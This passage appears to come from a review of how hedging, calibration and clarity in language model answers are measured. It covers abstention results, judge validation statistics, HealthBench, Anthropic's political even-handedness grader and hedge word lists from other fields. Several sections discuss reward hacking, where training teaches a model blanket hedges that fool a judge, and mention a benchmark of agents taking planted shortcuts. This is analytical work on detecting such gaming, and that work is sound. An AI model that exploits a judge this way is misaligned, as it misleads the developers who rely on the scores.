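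*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow a confidence threshold that the user sets, and reports that this is feasible across several benchmarks and model sizes. A model can abstain often without adjusting its abstentions to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) examines this distinction in open models.

Users seldom say how sure they want a model to be. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests with an unstated penalty have an advantage here, since the model has to work out for itself how much an error would matter. They also concede that grading answers as correct, incorrect or abstaining leaves out hedges. If a question about the lighthouse has a threshold of 75%, "probably in 1934" is graded the same as "in 1934". The model can avoid the risk only by saying "I don't know", which withholds the useful information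 that the change happened in the mid-1930s. Their 2025 paper suggested a better aim, which is to give the most useful response that meets the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 90%, that might be "between 1933 and 1936", but someone would have to decide how much credit such a range deserves.

### What system cards report

Some system cards, which developers publish with many new models to describe their tests and risks, now separate errors from abstentions. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 cards as evidence that o4-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. They report that Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score, which adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each incorrect answer. This score rewards guessing only when the guess has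 more than a 50% chance of being right, which is still too low a threshold for a question about a drug dose.

When the researchers ran the two OpenAI models themselves, they obtained these results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini has the better net score, −5 against −56. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly higher than o4-mini's. It had therefore been withholding some correct answers along with many wrong ones. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered its accuracy, so a developer can evidently resist the incentive to guess that right-or-wrong tests create. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable,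 because models can abstain when uncertain.

These figures show how often a model abstains, but not how well calibrated it is, so a reader can't use them to decide how much to trust an answer qualified with "probably". Calibration error wouldn't be enough either, as Kalai and colleagues point out. A model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, has a calibration error of zero, but a user who ignores the stated confidence will believe many falsehoods.

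### Two kinds of honest doubt

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) measures whether how decisively a model states a claim matches its internal confidence in that claim, rather than how often its claims are true. Both too much hedging and too little count as faults. For instance, if a model is equally likely to give two contradictory answers, its reply should express doubt. Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested a variety of models on factual questions and found that they did this poorly.

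In the lighthouse example, the two standards roughly agree, because 60 of the hundred samples gave 1934 and answers with that much agreement were right about 60% of the time. The standards differ when a model's answers are more consistent than accurate. Suppose it gives 1912 for another lighthouse in all hundred samples, but answers with that much agreement are right only 80% of the time. By Yona's standard, it should state the date plainly, while the Brier score would reward it for saying "80%".

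This gap shows up in the SimpleQA results. Subtracting the table's last column from the accuracy with the check gives the share of wrong answers that remained, between 9% and 20% of all questions. In these cases the model had judged its two answers consistent, and the one it gave was still wrong. (Two samples can agree by luck, so a hundred would probably have caught some of these errors.)

Expressed confidence that matches the facts is more useful to readers than confidence that matches the model's internal uncertainty, because readers want to know whether a date is right, not how sure the model is. But a developer needs correct answers to score confidence against the facts. To score it against internal uncertainty, a developer needs only repeated samples from the model, so this can be done even on questions that nobody has answered.

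If faithfulness were the reward, however, a policy could improve its score either by hedging whenever its samples disagree or by learning to give the same answer every time and stating it plainly. Some training already pushes models toward giving the same answer. Leng and colleagues note that earlier studies found output probability more sharply concentrated in models trained with human feedback. The weakness of this reward is that if training makes all hundred samples give 1934 but the date is still only 60% likely to be right, stating it plainly would count as faithful.

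## How a score for clarity or hedging is validated

A score can follow its own definition exactly and still be a poor measure of good hedging. To find out whether a score for clarity or hedging measures what its name promises, developers can use six tests, roughly in order of cost:

1. Do different raters give the same answer the same score?
2. Does an automated judge agree with experts?
3. Does the score still separate good answers from bad ones when they are equally long and fluent?
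4. Does it move in the right direction when someone edits only a hedge or an explanation?
5. Does it predict whether readers understand an answer and rely on it only when it is right?
6. Does it still work on answers from a model trained to raise it?

A score can pass the first few tests and fail the rest.

### Agreement between raters

Raw agreement is misleading when most answers get the same verdict. Suppose two raters each approve the hedging in 90% of answers but pick those answers at random. They will still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

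κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two raters each approve 90% of answers and agree on 85% of all answers, their kappa is only 0.17.

Macro-F1 deals with the same problem when one set of verdicts serves as the reference. For each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met", researchers calculate

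F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and then average the two values. TP counts the times the judge gives that verdict correctly, FP the times it gives it wrongly, and FN the times it should have given it but didn't. If 90% of answers meet a criterion, a judge that marks every answer as met is 90% accurate. Its F1 is 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.47. The medical benchmark *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses macro-F1 for this reason.

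High agreement between raters, whether measured as a percentage or by kappa, doesn't show that they are right. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, used two LLM judges that agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. People also labelled a few runs, most of them chosen because they were difficult. The two judges agreed on 23 of these runs, but the human label differed from theirs on 5 of the 23. The judges presumably made fewer mistakes on easy runs, but they evidently shared some errors. Similarly, crowdworkers who all prefer a confident tone can agree perfectly about which answer is best and still be wrong.

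### Agreement with experts

Agreement with experts is better evidence if the experts know something relevant that ordinary raters don't. A physician, for example, may know how strong the evidence for a drug is. But even a maritime historian would have to look up the date in the lighthouse answer, and check how often the model gets such dates right, to judge its "probably".

Experts also disagree with each other, so researchers usually compare the judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement among themselves. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this comparison a rule, using the majority verdict of three senior physicians as the reference. It accepts a judge if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' values, or if the 95% confidence interval around the judge's value includes the physicians' average.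 The benchmark used 159 answers. With far fewer, a noticeably worse judge might have met the second condition, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval.

### Length, edits and readers

Researchers can separate a score from length by comparing answers of similar length. The WebGPT reward model that Singhal and colleagues tested did little better than chance on such comparisons. The specific hedge about the lighthouse has 20 words and the blanket hedge has 25, so a score that mostly measures length would rank the blanket hedge first. But the plain statement has only 8 words, so a correction that treats all extra words as padding would also lower the specific hedge's score, even though its extra words are useful.

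Controlled edits, such as the paired rewrites in the experiments on jargon and vagueness, test more directly what a score responds to. A test of hedging needs edits that should raise the score and edits that should lower it. Adding "probably" to a date should raise the score if the model is right about such dates 60% of the time, and lower it if the model is right 99% of the time. A score based only on a word list gives "probably" the same credit in both cases. However, edits can reveal only the errors that someone thought to test for, and training may lead a model to exploit others.

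Scores for clarity and hedging are supposed to help readers, so the fifth test measures what readers do. For clarity, researchers can ask readers questions they should be able to answer after reading. For hedging, researchers can record whether readers rely on right answers and check wrong ones, as Zhou and colleagues did in their game with the AI agent Marvin.

The result depends on how serious mistakes are. In that game, people relied on plain statements 86% of the time and on hedged ones about 10% of the time. Suppose they rely at the same rates on an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and gain a point when it is right and lose one when it is wrong. They then average 0.17 points with the plain statement and 0.02 with the hedge. If they lose three points for a wrong answer instead, they average −0.52 and −0.06, and the hedge is better. Researchers therefore have to decide how serious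 errors are before they can use readers' behaviour to validate a score for hedging.

### Answers optimised against the score

The first five tests usually involve ordinary answers, and training changes which answers a judge sees. Suppose a judge makes only one kind of mistake, which is to accept blanket hedges that experts reject. Blanket hedges appear in 2% of ordinary answers, so the judge agrees with the experts 98% of the time. Training then spreads them to 80% of answers. If the experts would pass 70% of the answers without a blanket hedge, both before and after training, the results are:

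| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a blanket hedge | 2% | 80% |
| Judge agrees with experts | 98% | 20% |
| Answers the judge passes | 71% | 94% |
| Answers the experts pass | 69% | 14% |

Neither the judge nor the experts have changed. A developer who watches only the judge's verdicts sees a large improvement. Correcting for chance agreement would not have warned the developer, because kappa before training is about 0.95.

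Checking more ordinary answers doesn't help much. A random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no blanket hedges. A sample of 500 will contain about ten, but the judge's errors on them will seem minor because it scores the rest so well. The developer has to check answers from the model in training, and keep checking as the answers change. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate, which compares successive checkpoints, is one way to do this.

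### HealthBench

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, which 262 physicians helped to build. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* (2025). Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Some criteria concern clarity. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) gives the example of avoiding technical jargon.

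For hedging, HealthBench takes account of the kind of uncertainty a question involves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) explains that physicians sorted some of the conversations into three groups. In the first, the uncertainty is reducible because the user left something out or was ambiguous, as when a parent asks about a dose without giving the child's weight. In the second, it is irreducible because medicine has no settled answer. The third group involves no real uncertainty. A benchmark can use these labels to treat the same caveat as warranted on one question and needless on another, which isn't possible with only a general instruction to acknowledge uncertainty.

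OpenAI checked its grader, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 physician judgments of whether an answer met a criterion. The grader's macro-F1 was 0.709, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. If it marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, as the physicians did, this macro-F1 implies that they agreed with roughly 79% of its verdicts overall, but only about 55% of its "not met" verdicts.

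The physicians' ratings are an unreliable reference. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Two physicians who each passed 77% of answers at random would disagree on about 35%, so the physicians' kappa is only about 0.36.

Physicians disagreed least often on the hedging criteria, in 19.2% of cases, and most often on criteria about asking for missing context, in 30.0%. The low figure for hedging doesn't by itself show that the physicians agreed more than they would by chance, because the rate of chance disagreement depends on how many answers passed. If 89% passed, two physicians voting at random at that rate would disagree on 19.6% of answers, so the observed agreement would be about what chance would produce.

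Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with reducible uncertainty, where the user had left out information, compared with 13.4% of cases with only irreducible uncertainty, where the medicine itself is unsettled, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. The extra disagreement apparently comes from having to guess the missing information, so giving raters fuller scenarios might reduce it. However, the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

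The physician judgments in OpenAI's check of the grader cover only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, so they provide little evidence about the tens of thousands of others.

Second, a physician can correctly report that an answer meets a criterion even when the criterion is faulty. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, found faulty criteria when they adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. One criterion deducted eight points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another rubric awarded seven points for stopping a medication and also deducted ten for stopping it. A grader that applied these criteria perfectly would still agree closely with physicians who applied them correctly.

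Such faults can also leave the ranking of models almost unchanged. Hisada and colleagues graded 18 models twice, first with criteria they had only translated and then with criteria physicians had adapted to Japanese healthcare, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.82. Yet when they graded identical answers both ways, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when they regraded unchanged ones. In one case, a model correctly told a user with chest pain to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The translated criteria required Brazilian emergency numbers, so the answer scored 0.51 instead of 0.84.

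The physician judgments cannot show whether readers understood the answers or made better decisions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, an outside study of optimised answers, a higher HealthBench score came with a large loss on criteria that physicians had agreed on.

OpenAI has since released *HealthBench Professional*, a benchmark based on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. At least three physicians wrote and reviewed each rubric over three phases, which should catch contradictions like the one about the medication. The benchmark also deducts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters. This discourages padding, but a short answer still loses no points for a one-sentence blanket hedge.

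### Anthropic's even-handedness evaluation

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an evaluation with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching the same political topic from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether both sides got equally helpful answers, whether each answer acknowledges opposing views, and whether the model refused. For requests to explain or analyse something, "equally helpful" includes being equally clear.

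The score for opposing views is in effect a hedging score. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* (2025), the grader looks for opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats, and rates the answer from 1, for a clear, confident argument, to 5, for an answer so hedged that its position is hard to make out. The published figure is the percentage of answers for which the grader assigns a probability above 50% to a score of 4 or 5. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest, at 46%.

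Anthropic treats a higher percentage as a sign that a model considers counterarguments more often. That may be true on average, but the scale measures both fair accounts of the other side and general caveats, and its top score describes a fault. The grader also doesn't assess whether the evidence justifies the doubt, so a model could raise its score by adding blanket hedges to every political answer.

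Anthropic checked its grader, Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 250 prompts. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict as GPT-5 in 92% of cases and as Opus 4.1 in 94%. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.55 and 0.76. If the 92% and the 0.55 describe the same comparison, chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement, because most pairs were even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges this imbalance and recommends comparing the figures with human agreement instead.

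In a similar evaluation, human graders apparently agreed with each other 85% of the time, and Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent than people. But Anthropic does not report the second test, which is how often its grader agreed with people.

The evidence for the hedging score is weaker. When Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5's verdicts with GPT-5's, it lowered the probability at which a Sonnet verdict counted as hedging from 0.5 to 0.1, because 0.1 gave the best match. GPT-5 therefore seems to have found heavy hedging in many more answers than Sonnet did at the published threshold of 0.5. The two graders' overall scores for the models correlated at 0.76. If that is based on the six models in the study, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.97.

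Anthropic read the answers on which the graders disagreed and found a problem that could not be seen from an agreement rate of 92%. According to *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), GPT-5 sometimes accepted a blanket hedge as a neutral answer. It rated a pair as even-handed even though one answer said only that the issue is complex and that people see it differently. Sonnet marked such pairs as uneven.

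Anthropic reports no tests with controlled edits, measurements of what readers learned, or tests on a model trained to raise these scores. It uses reinforcement learning to encourage related traits in Claude, such as discussing politics objectively and with nuance. Some of the graded answers therefore came from Claude models trained towards a similar goal, and one of those models, Sonnet 4.5, was also the grader. The results show no obvious sign that this favoured Claude, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored slightly higher on even-handedness.

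Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It refers readers to the published method and does not mention a new check of the grader.

### When raters stand for different readers

Kappa and macro-F1 count every disagreement as a failure, but raters can disagree because readers need different things. An explanation of a drug interaction that names the enzymes might get 5 out of 5 for clarity from pharmacists and 1 from patients. With equal numbers of each, the average is 3, the same score as an answer that everyone finds mediocre. If 60% of the raters were patients, training on all the raters' comparisons could produce a model that almost never writes for pharmacists.

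If each rating is the sum of the answer's quality, a bias shared by all raters and some individual noise, averaging n ratings divides the variance of the noise by n but leaves the shared bias unchanged. The average rating from a hundred crowdworkers who dislike hedges will therefore be precise but too low for hedged answers.

It is often hard to tell whether raters disagree because they have considered differences of opinion or because individual raters are inconsistent. In the HealthBench data, Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to some physicians being stricter than others, and 15.8% to the criteria. The remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case or is random. No physician judged the same case twice, so these data can't separate the two explanations. A majority vote wouldn't settle the matter either, because 94% of the cases had only two physicians.

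When researchers know which groups of raters matter, they can report each group's ratings separately. An average approval of 50% could mean 50% in each of two groups, or 90% in one and 10% in the other. *A Large-Scale Human Evaluation of AI Responses* (2026) had people on opposing political sides rate AI answers on 20 issues and looked for answers that both sides approved of. The sides strongly disagreed about the issues, but answers could win high approval from both on all 20, so people who disagree about a policy can still agree that an answer treats it fairly.

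The same study found that default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not. Anthropic's evaluation could miss such a lean because it compares the help each side gets on request and doesn't measure whether people on either side find the answers fair.

### Checking a judge before and during training

Some developers still approve a judge as a reward based on its accuracy on ordinary outputs. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) compared a judge with human labels for 296 attempts at smartphone tasks. The judge was 90% accurate on English tasks and 89% accurate on Chinese ones, which the paper considered good enough to use it in reinforcement learning. This is better than no check, but the attempts came from agents that had not yet been trained against the judge.

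*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) states that it did not measure its judge's agreement with people or other judges. Its main check is that the reward also rose on questions left out of training. That rise is evidence that the model did not just memorise the training questions, but it is not evidence against exploitation of the judge, because a blanket hedge that gets an undeservedly high score on one question will probably get one on the next.

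*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. Of the answers a judge gives a reward of 0.8, about 80% should be correct, even as the policy changes. The judge in the table above would fail, because after training it passes 94% of answers, while the experts pass only 14%.

A more accurate judge is not always better for training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared judges that marked each criterion as true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. Models trained on the ratings scored higher than models trained on the true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger of two judges, they scored higher in 7 of 8, although that judge's ratings were less accurate than its verdicts in all four settings.

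The likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties. The training method compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from them when they all get the same reward. But many of the differences were small, and language models supplied both the reference labels and the final grades, so the result is not evidence that people would prefer the answers.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, developed a protocol that continues the checks during training. Their subject is safety, not hedging. The judge, Jev, gives the probability that an answer is harmful. The protocol has four stages:

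- Before training, the developers fix the judge's question and a confidence threshold above which its verdicts are at least 95% accurate on a small calibration set.
- They compare the judge with human labels to see which way it errs. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers but never confidently flagged a harmless one.
- During training, two other models look for harmful answers that the judge confidently passes.
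- At the end, people label a sample of late answers.

In the third stage, Lee and colleagues track the harmful answers that the judge misses, both as a share of harmful answers and as a share of all answers. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers in 1,000 before training, and the judge misses 10 of them. After training, the model gives 20 in 1,000, and the judge misses 5. The share of harmful answers that the judge misses rises from 10% to 25%, but missed harmful answers fall from 1% to 0.5% of all answers, so users encounter half as many. The protocol rejects a reward only if missed harmful answers rise as a share of all answers.

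When the reward was Jev's probability, this measure fell in all 11 runs according to the main reference model, though only seven of the declines were statistically significant. Lee and colleagues then rounded the same judge's probabilities to pass or fail. In both runs with this reward, missed harm rose, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The judge was the same, so no test of its accuracy before training could have predicted the difference. A standard safety benchmark didn't reveal the problem either, because the trained models still did better on it than the original one. (These were small models with two runs for most conditions, and the researchers had fixed only the rule for the confidence threshold in advance.)

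Of the answers that Jev confidently passed but the main reference model flagged as unsafe or controversial, human annotators judged only 13.3% harmful, so the reference model had greatly overstated the problem. But the two annotators had low agreement (a kappa of 0.21) and never both labelled the same one of these answers harmful. A similar audit of a hedging score would need people who can tell warranted doubt from an empty caveat, and physicians' low agreement on HealthBench suggests that even experts would often disagree.

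## Hedging measures from other fields and whether they transfer

Physicians and LLM judges often disagree about whether an answer hedges well. Counting hedge words avoids this problem because the same list always gives the same number for the same answer. Linguists, psychologists and finance researchers have used such lists for decades, and a developer can run one over a million answers at almost no cost. But researchers built each list for one kind of text and checked it against one kind of outcome, such as the movement of a share price, not against whether a language model had good reason to be unsure.

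### What linguists mean by a hedge

The linguist George Lakoff introduced the term "hedge" in 1972 for expressions that blur or sharpen the edges of a category, as in "a penguin is sort of a bird" or "strictly speaking, a tomato is a fruit." A speaker who says these things may have no doubt about penguins or tomatoes, so hedges in Lakoff's sense are not always signs of uncertainty.

Ken Hyland, who began studying research articles in the 1990s, examined why writers hedge. By his account, a writer may use a phrase like "these results suggest" to state accurately how far the evidence goes, to protect themselves in case the claim turns out to be wrong, or to leave readers room to disagree. Readers learn how far to trust the claim only if the writer used the phrase for the first purpose. A word list can't separate the three purposes because the words are the same in each case.

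### Cues and their scope

Computer scientists became interested in hedges because they wanted to collect facts from scientific papers automatically. A program that gathers reports of interacting proteins shouldn't record "may interact" as an established interaction. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition in which 23 teams built programs to recognise hedged passages.

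The biomedical part of the competition used BioScope, a collection of texts in which linguists had marked cues and their scope by hand. The cue is the smallest expression that conveys the uncertainty, such as "may", "suggest", "probable" or "or". The scope is the longest stretch of the sentence that the cue makes uncertain. In "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", the cue is "raises the question of", and the scope also includes "cystitis". A program that ignores everything within the scope would still extract the bladder wall thickening, which the sentence states as fact.

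The other texts came from Wikipedia, whose editors flag "weasel" words. These seem to say something important but are vague or unsourced. Examples include "some people claim" and "it is known", but also superlatives and words like "clearly", which strengthen a claim rather than hedge it.

| Task | Best score, biomedical text | Best score, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Find the uncertain sentences | 86.4 | 60.2 |
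| Find the exact cue | 81.3 | 36.5 |
| Find the exact cue and its exact scope | 57.3 | not part of the competition |

(The scores are F1 values multiplied by 100. Only four teams submitted cues for Wikipedia.)

The Wikipedia scores are lower even though uncertain sentences were more common there, which made guessing more effective. A program that called every sentence uncertain would have scored about 38 on Wikipedia, compared with 27 on the biomedical articles. The best program on Wikipedia found only 52% of the uncertain sentences.

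Most teams trained their Wikipedia programs on Wikipedia text, so this gap is not mainly a failure of transfer. Farkas and colleagues suggest that biomedical sentences follow relatively simple patterns, while weasel words are more varied. They had also made the Wikipedia test harder by including typical weasel words in harmless contexts. One team raised its Wikipedia score from 47.0 to 58.7 by adding the biomedical examples to its training data, so material from another field can be a useful supplement.

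An assistant's answers cover as many subjects as an encyclopedia, so the Wikipedia scores are probably the better guide to how well such programs would detect hedging in them. Current language models would presumably beat programs from 2010. But someone would still have to decide whether "clearly" and "some people" belong on the same list as "probably", and the competition's organisers decided this differently for the two kinds of text.

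### Counting words in essays and company reports

Psychologists often use Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that reports what percentage of a text's words fall into each of many categories. They mostly use these percentages to look for links between people's writing and their personality or state of mind. The category for tentativeness includes "maybe" and "perhaps", but also common words such as "if" and "or". Frequent use of "if" and "or" over a long diary may reveal something about the writer, but in a single answer from an assistant, the "or" in "fry it in butter or oil" raises the score as much as a "perhaps" that expresses real doubt.

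Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, made word lists for 10-Ks, the annual reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their uncertainty list has 285 words, such as "approximate", "depend" and "fluctuate". They also list 27 weak modal words, such as "could" and "might", and 19 strong modal words, such as "always" and "must". A report's basic score is the share of its words that are on a list. An alternative score gives less weight to words that appear very often or in most reports.

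They tested the lists on 50,115 reports from 1994 to 2008. Uncertain words made up 1.2% of the average report. When that proportion was one standard deviation (0.32 percentage points) higher, the company's stock returned about 0.13 percentage points less over the four days from the filing date, after adjusting for factors such as company size and industry. The stock price also fluctuated more over the following year. These effects are small. In similar regressions with lists of negative words, all the factors together explained only about 2.5% of the variation in returns.

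Reports with more strong modal words also preceded lower returns and larger fluctuations. If the lists measured how sure managers were, one would expect "must" and "might" to predict opposite outcomes. The lists predict how investors react, which is what Loughran and McDonald wanted to know, but this does not show that they measure doubt.

### Ratings of certainty, the meaning of "likely", and readability

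Other measures use readers' judgments. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021), Pei and Jurgens had people rate how certain a scientific finding sounds, both overall and in particular aspects, such as a number. For example, "The drug cured roughly 40 patients" states the cure firmly but gives only an approximate number. They conclude that people can annotate certainty at both levels and that programs can learn to predict it. They also found that hedges explain only part of how certain a finding sounds. Ratings by aspect would suit the specific hedge about the lighthouse, which states the decade firmly but leaves the year uncertain. But someone would still need to establish how certain a sentence ought to sound, which these ratings don't measure.

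Researchers who study verbal probability measure what number people have in mind when they read or write a word like "likely". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, recalled in 1964 that colleagues who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" had meant anything from 20% to 80%. He proposed that "probable" should mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. In experiments published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that many readers of the panel's sentences took "very likely" to mean well below 90%.

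By either official scale, "probably in 1934" is slightly too strong for a date with a 60% chance of being right. A reader who takes "probably" to mean 75% would be harmed only a little, with an expected Brier score of 0.26 instead of 0.24. A reader who takes it to mean 90% would have a worse score of 0.33. The size of the error therefore depends on how the reader interprets the word, so we can't measure it by counting how often the word appears.

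How people respond to a hedge also depends on the speaker's record. Zhou and colleagues, who ran the reliance game with the AI agent Marvin, found that some of his overconfident mistakes made people more likely to rely on his hedged answers. They did so 9% of the time, compared with 3% in the comparison condition, although every hedged answer was wrong. People also varied greatly in how they responded to expressions between a hedge and a strengthener.

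The Flesch-Kincaid grade measures readability. Researchers derived the formula for the US Navy in 1975 from tests of how well sailors understood passages from training manuals:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A grade of 8 is supposed to mean that an American eighth-grader could follow the text. The formula uses only sentence length and word length. It works as a rough guide because writers who use long sentences and words usually also write about harder things.

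### Scoring the lighthouse answers

Anyone who takes one of these hedge counts and uses it to judge a model's answers is making four assumptions:

- The listed words express doubt in this kind of text.
- The hedge applies to the claim that matters.
- More hedging means more real uncertainty.
- The writer is not trying to change the count.

The table shows some of the measures for the four answers about the lighthouse. "Biomedical cues" is a simple count of words of the kinds Farkas and colleagues list, with "not sure" counted as "unsure". For the readability grade, syllables in dates are counted as read aloud.

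| Answer | Biomedical cues | Finance list: uncertain words | Finance list: strong modal words | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Specific hedge | 2 ("probably", "not sure") | 1 ("probably") | 0 | 12.3 |
| Blanket hedge | 1 ("can") | 1 ("vary") | 2 ("always", "best") | 10.5 |
| Vague answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.6 |

The biomedical count correctly ranks the specific hedge first. But it ranks the blanket hedge above the plain statement, although both assert the same date equally firmly. It also gives the vague answer the same score as the plain statement, because the vague answer is evasive without using hedge words. The finance list for uncertainty doesn't distinguish the specific hedge from the blanket one. The blanket hedge is the most confident of the four answers by the list of strong modal words, because it includes the phrase "always best"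 in its advice to check. None of the answers contains a word from the weak modal list.

A small edit reverses the one correct ranking. If the caveat reads "Historical records can vary and may be incomplete, so it might be wise to check", the blanket hedge has three cues and ranks above the specific one.

The readability grade makes the blanket hedge almost two years easier than the specific hedge, largely because it has a full stop in the middle. Splitting the specific hedge into two sentences before "I'm not sure" and dropping the "but" lowers its grade from 12.3 to 8.6, below that of the plain statement. The information stays the same. (The formula was meant for longer passages, where a single full stop matters less, but a model can add full stops to a long answer as well.)

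### Words that mean something else

Loughran and McDonald made their own word lists because existing ones did badly on company reports. Earlier researchers had counted negative words with a general Harvard dictionary that psychologists and sociologists had developed. In the 10-Ks, 73.8% of the words counted as negative with this dictionary were not negative in a financial context. For example, "tax", "cost", "capital" and "liability" appear in nearly every annual report, and "vice" mostly refers to vice-presidents.

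Some of these errors were random noise, but others depended on the industry. The Harvard list counts "mine", "cancer" and "crude" as negative, so reports from mining, drug and oil companies seemed negative whatever the companies' results. In one mining company's 1999 report, "mine" made up more than a quarter of the words counted as negative. A researcher who used this list to compare industries could have mistaken a company's line of business for a negative tone.

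The proportion of words from the Harvard list showed no clear relation to stock returns after filing, while the proportion from the new financial list was related to them. But when Loughran and McDonald gave less weight to very common words, the two lists performed about equally well. A badly fitting list can therefore still be useful if its worst errors involve a few frequent words and those words are given less weight.

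Diction, another general text-analysis tool, apparently did no better. Larocco (2015), in *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis (Digest Summary)*, reports on a study of more than 77,000 10-Ks that found Diction unsuitable for measuring their tone and the Loughran-McDonald dictionary superior. Loughran and McDonald carried out that study themselves, so they were not neutral judges. Loughran and McDonald (2021), in *Textual Analysis in Finance*, also point out that their own lists were not designed for the slang, symbols and sarcasm of tweets.

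Some words on lists of hedges would be miscounted in an assistant's answers, as "mine" and "vice" were in the earlier example. The offer "If you'd like, I can also suggest some places to visit" contains "if", "can" and "suggest", which all appear on such lists, but it expresses no doubt. If a new version of the model makes such offers more often, it will seem more cautious when measured with a borrowed list. Differences between subjects could mislead in the same way as differences between industries. Computer code is full of "if" and "or", so a model might seem more tentative about programming than about history.

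### A list made from model output

Zhou and colleagues avoided many of these problems by collecting their hedges from language models. They collected about 125,000 responses by putting 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models with 49 prompts, most of which asked the models to express their certainty, to reason step by step, or both. The researchers read through responses from each family of models, noted the expressions of certainty and doubt, and wrote search patterns to find them automatically. They checked a random sample of 100 by hand and repeated the process six times, until the accuracy was above 90%. The final list has 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges.

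Many of the entries are whole phrases, which helps a search avoid miscounting words that have other uses. For example, "I'm not sure" is a hedge, but a count of single words might treat "sure" as a sign of confidence. The researchers considered training a program to recognise the markers instead, but note that this would have made the method less transparent.

The accuracy figure may not account for hedges that the patterns missed, because the samples may have contained only expressions that the patterns had already found. Zhou and colleagues also warn that others may need to adapt the list for text unlike theirs. They studied answers that models available in 2023 gave to multiple-choice questions. A current model writing several pages about a medical decision will express doubt in ways that did not appear in those answers, for instance by describing what the available trials left out.

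Even an unchanged list's flags can become less accurate when hedges become rarer. Suppose the list finds 90% of hedged answers and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If 14% of answers contain a hedge, the list flags 14.3% of answers, and 88% of those really have one. If training reduces hedging to 2% of answers, the list flags 3.8%, and only 48% of those really have one.

A word list therefore needs updating. In finance, the University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* records the year each word was added to or removed from a category, and its February 2024 edition draws on earnings calls as well as 10-Ks. Language models change faster than annual reports, so a list for their output would need updating more often.

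Each language also needs its own list of hedges, and counts from different languages are hard to compare. The many hedges in GPT-4o's Japanese answers, for example, may reflect the conventions of polite Japanese rather than greater uncertainty.

Some recent work measures hedging without a fixed list of expressions. The grader in Anthropic's political evaluation and the small network that Movva and colleagues used can both detect expressions that nobody thought to list. But both also grouped honest doubt with other things, so researchers still need to define what counts as good hedging.

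### Which claim the hedge belongs to

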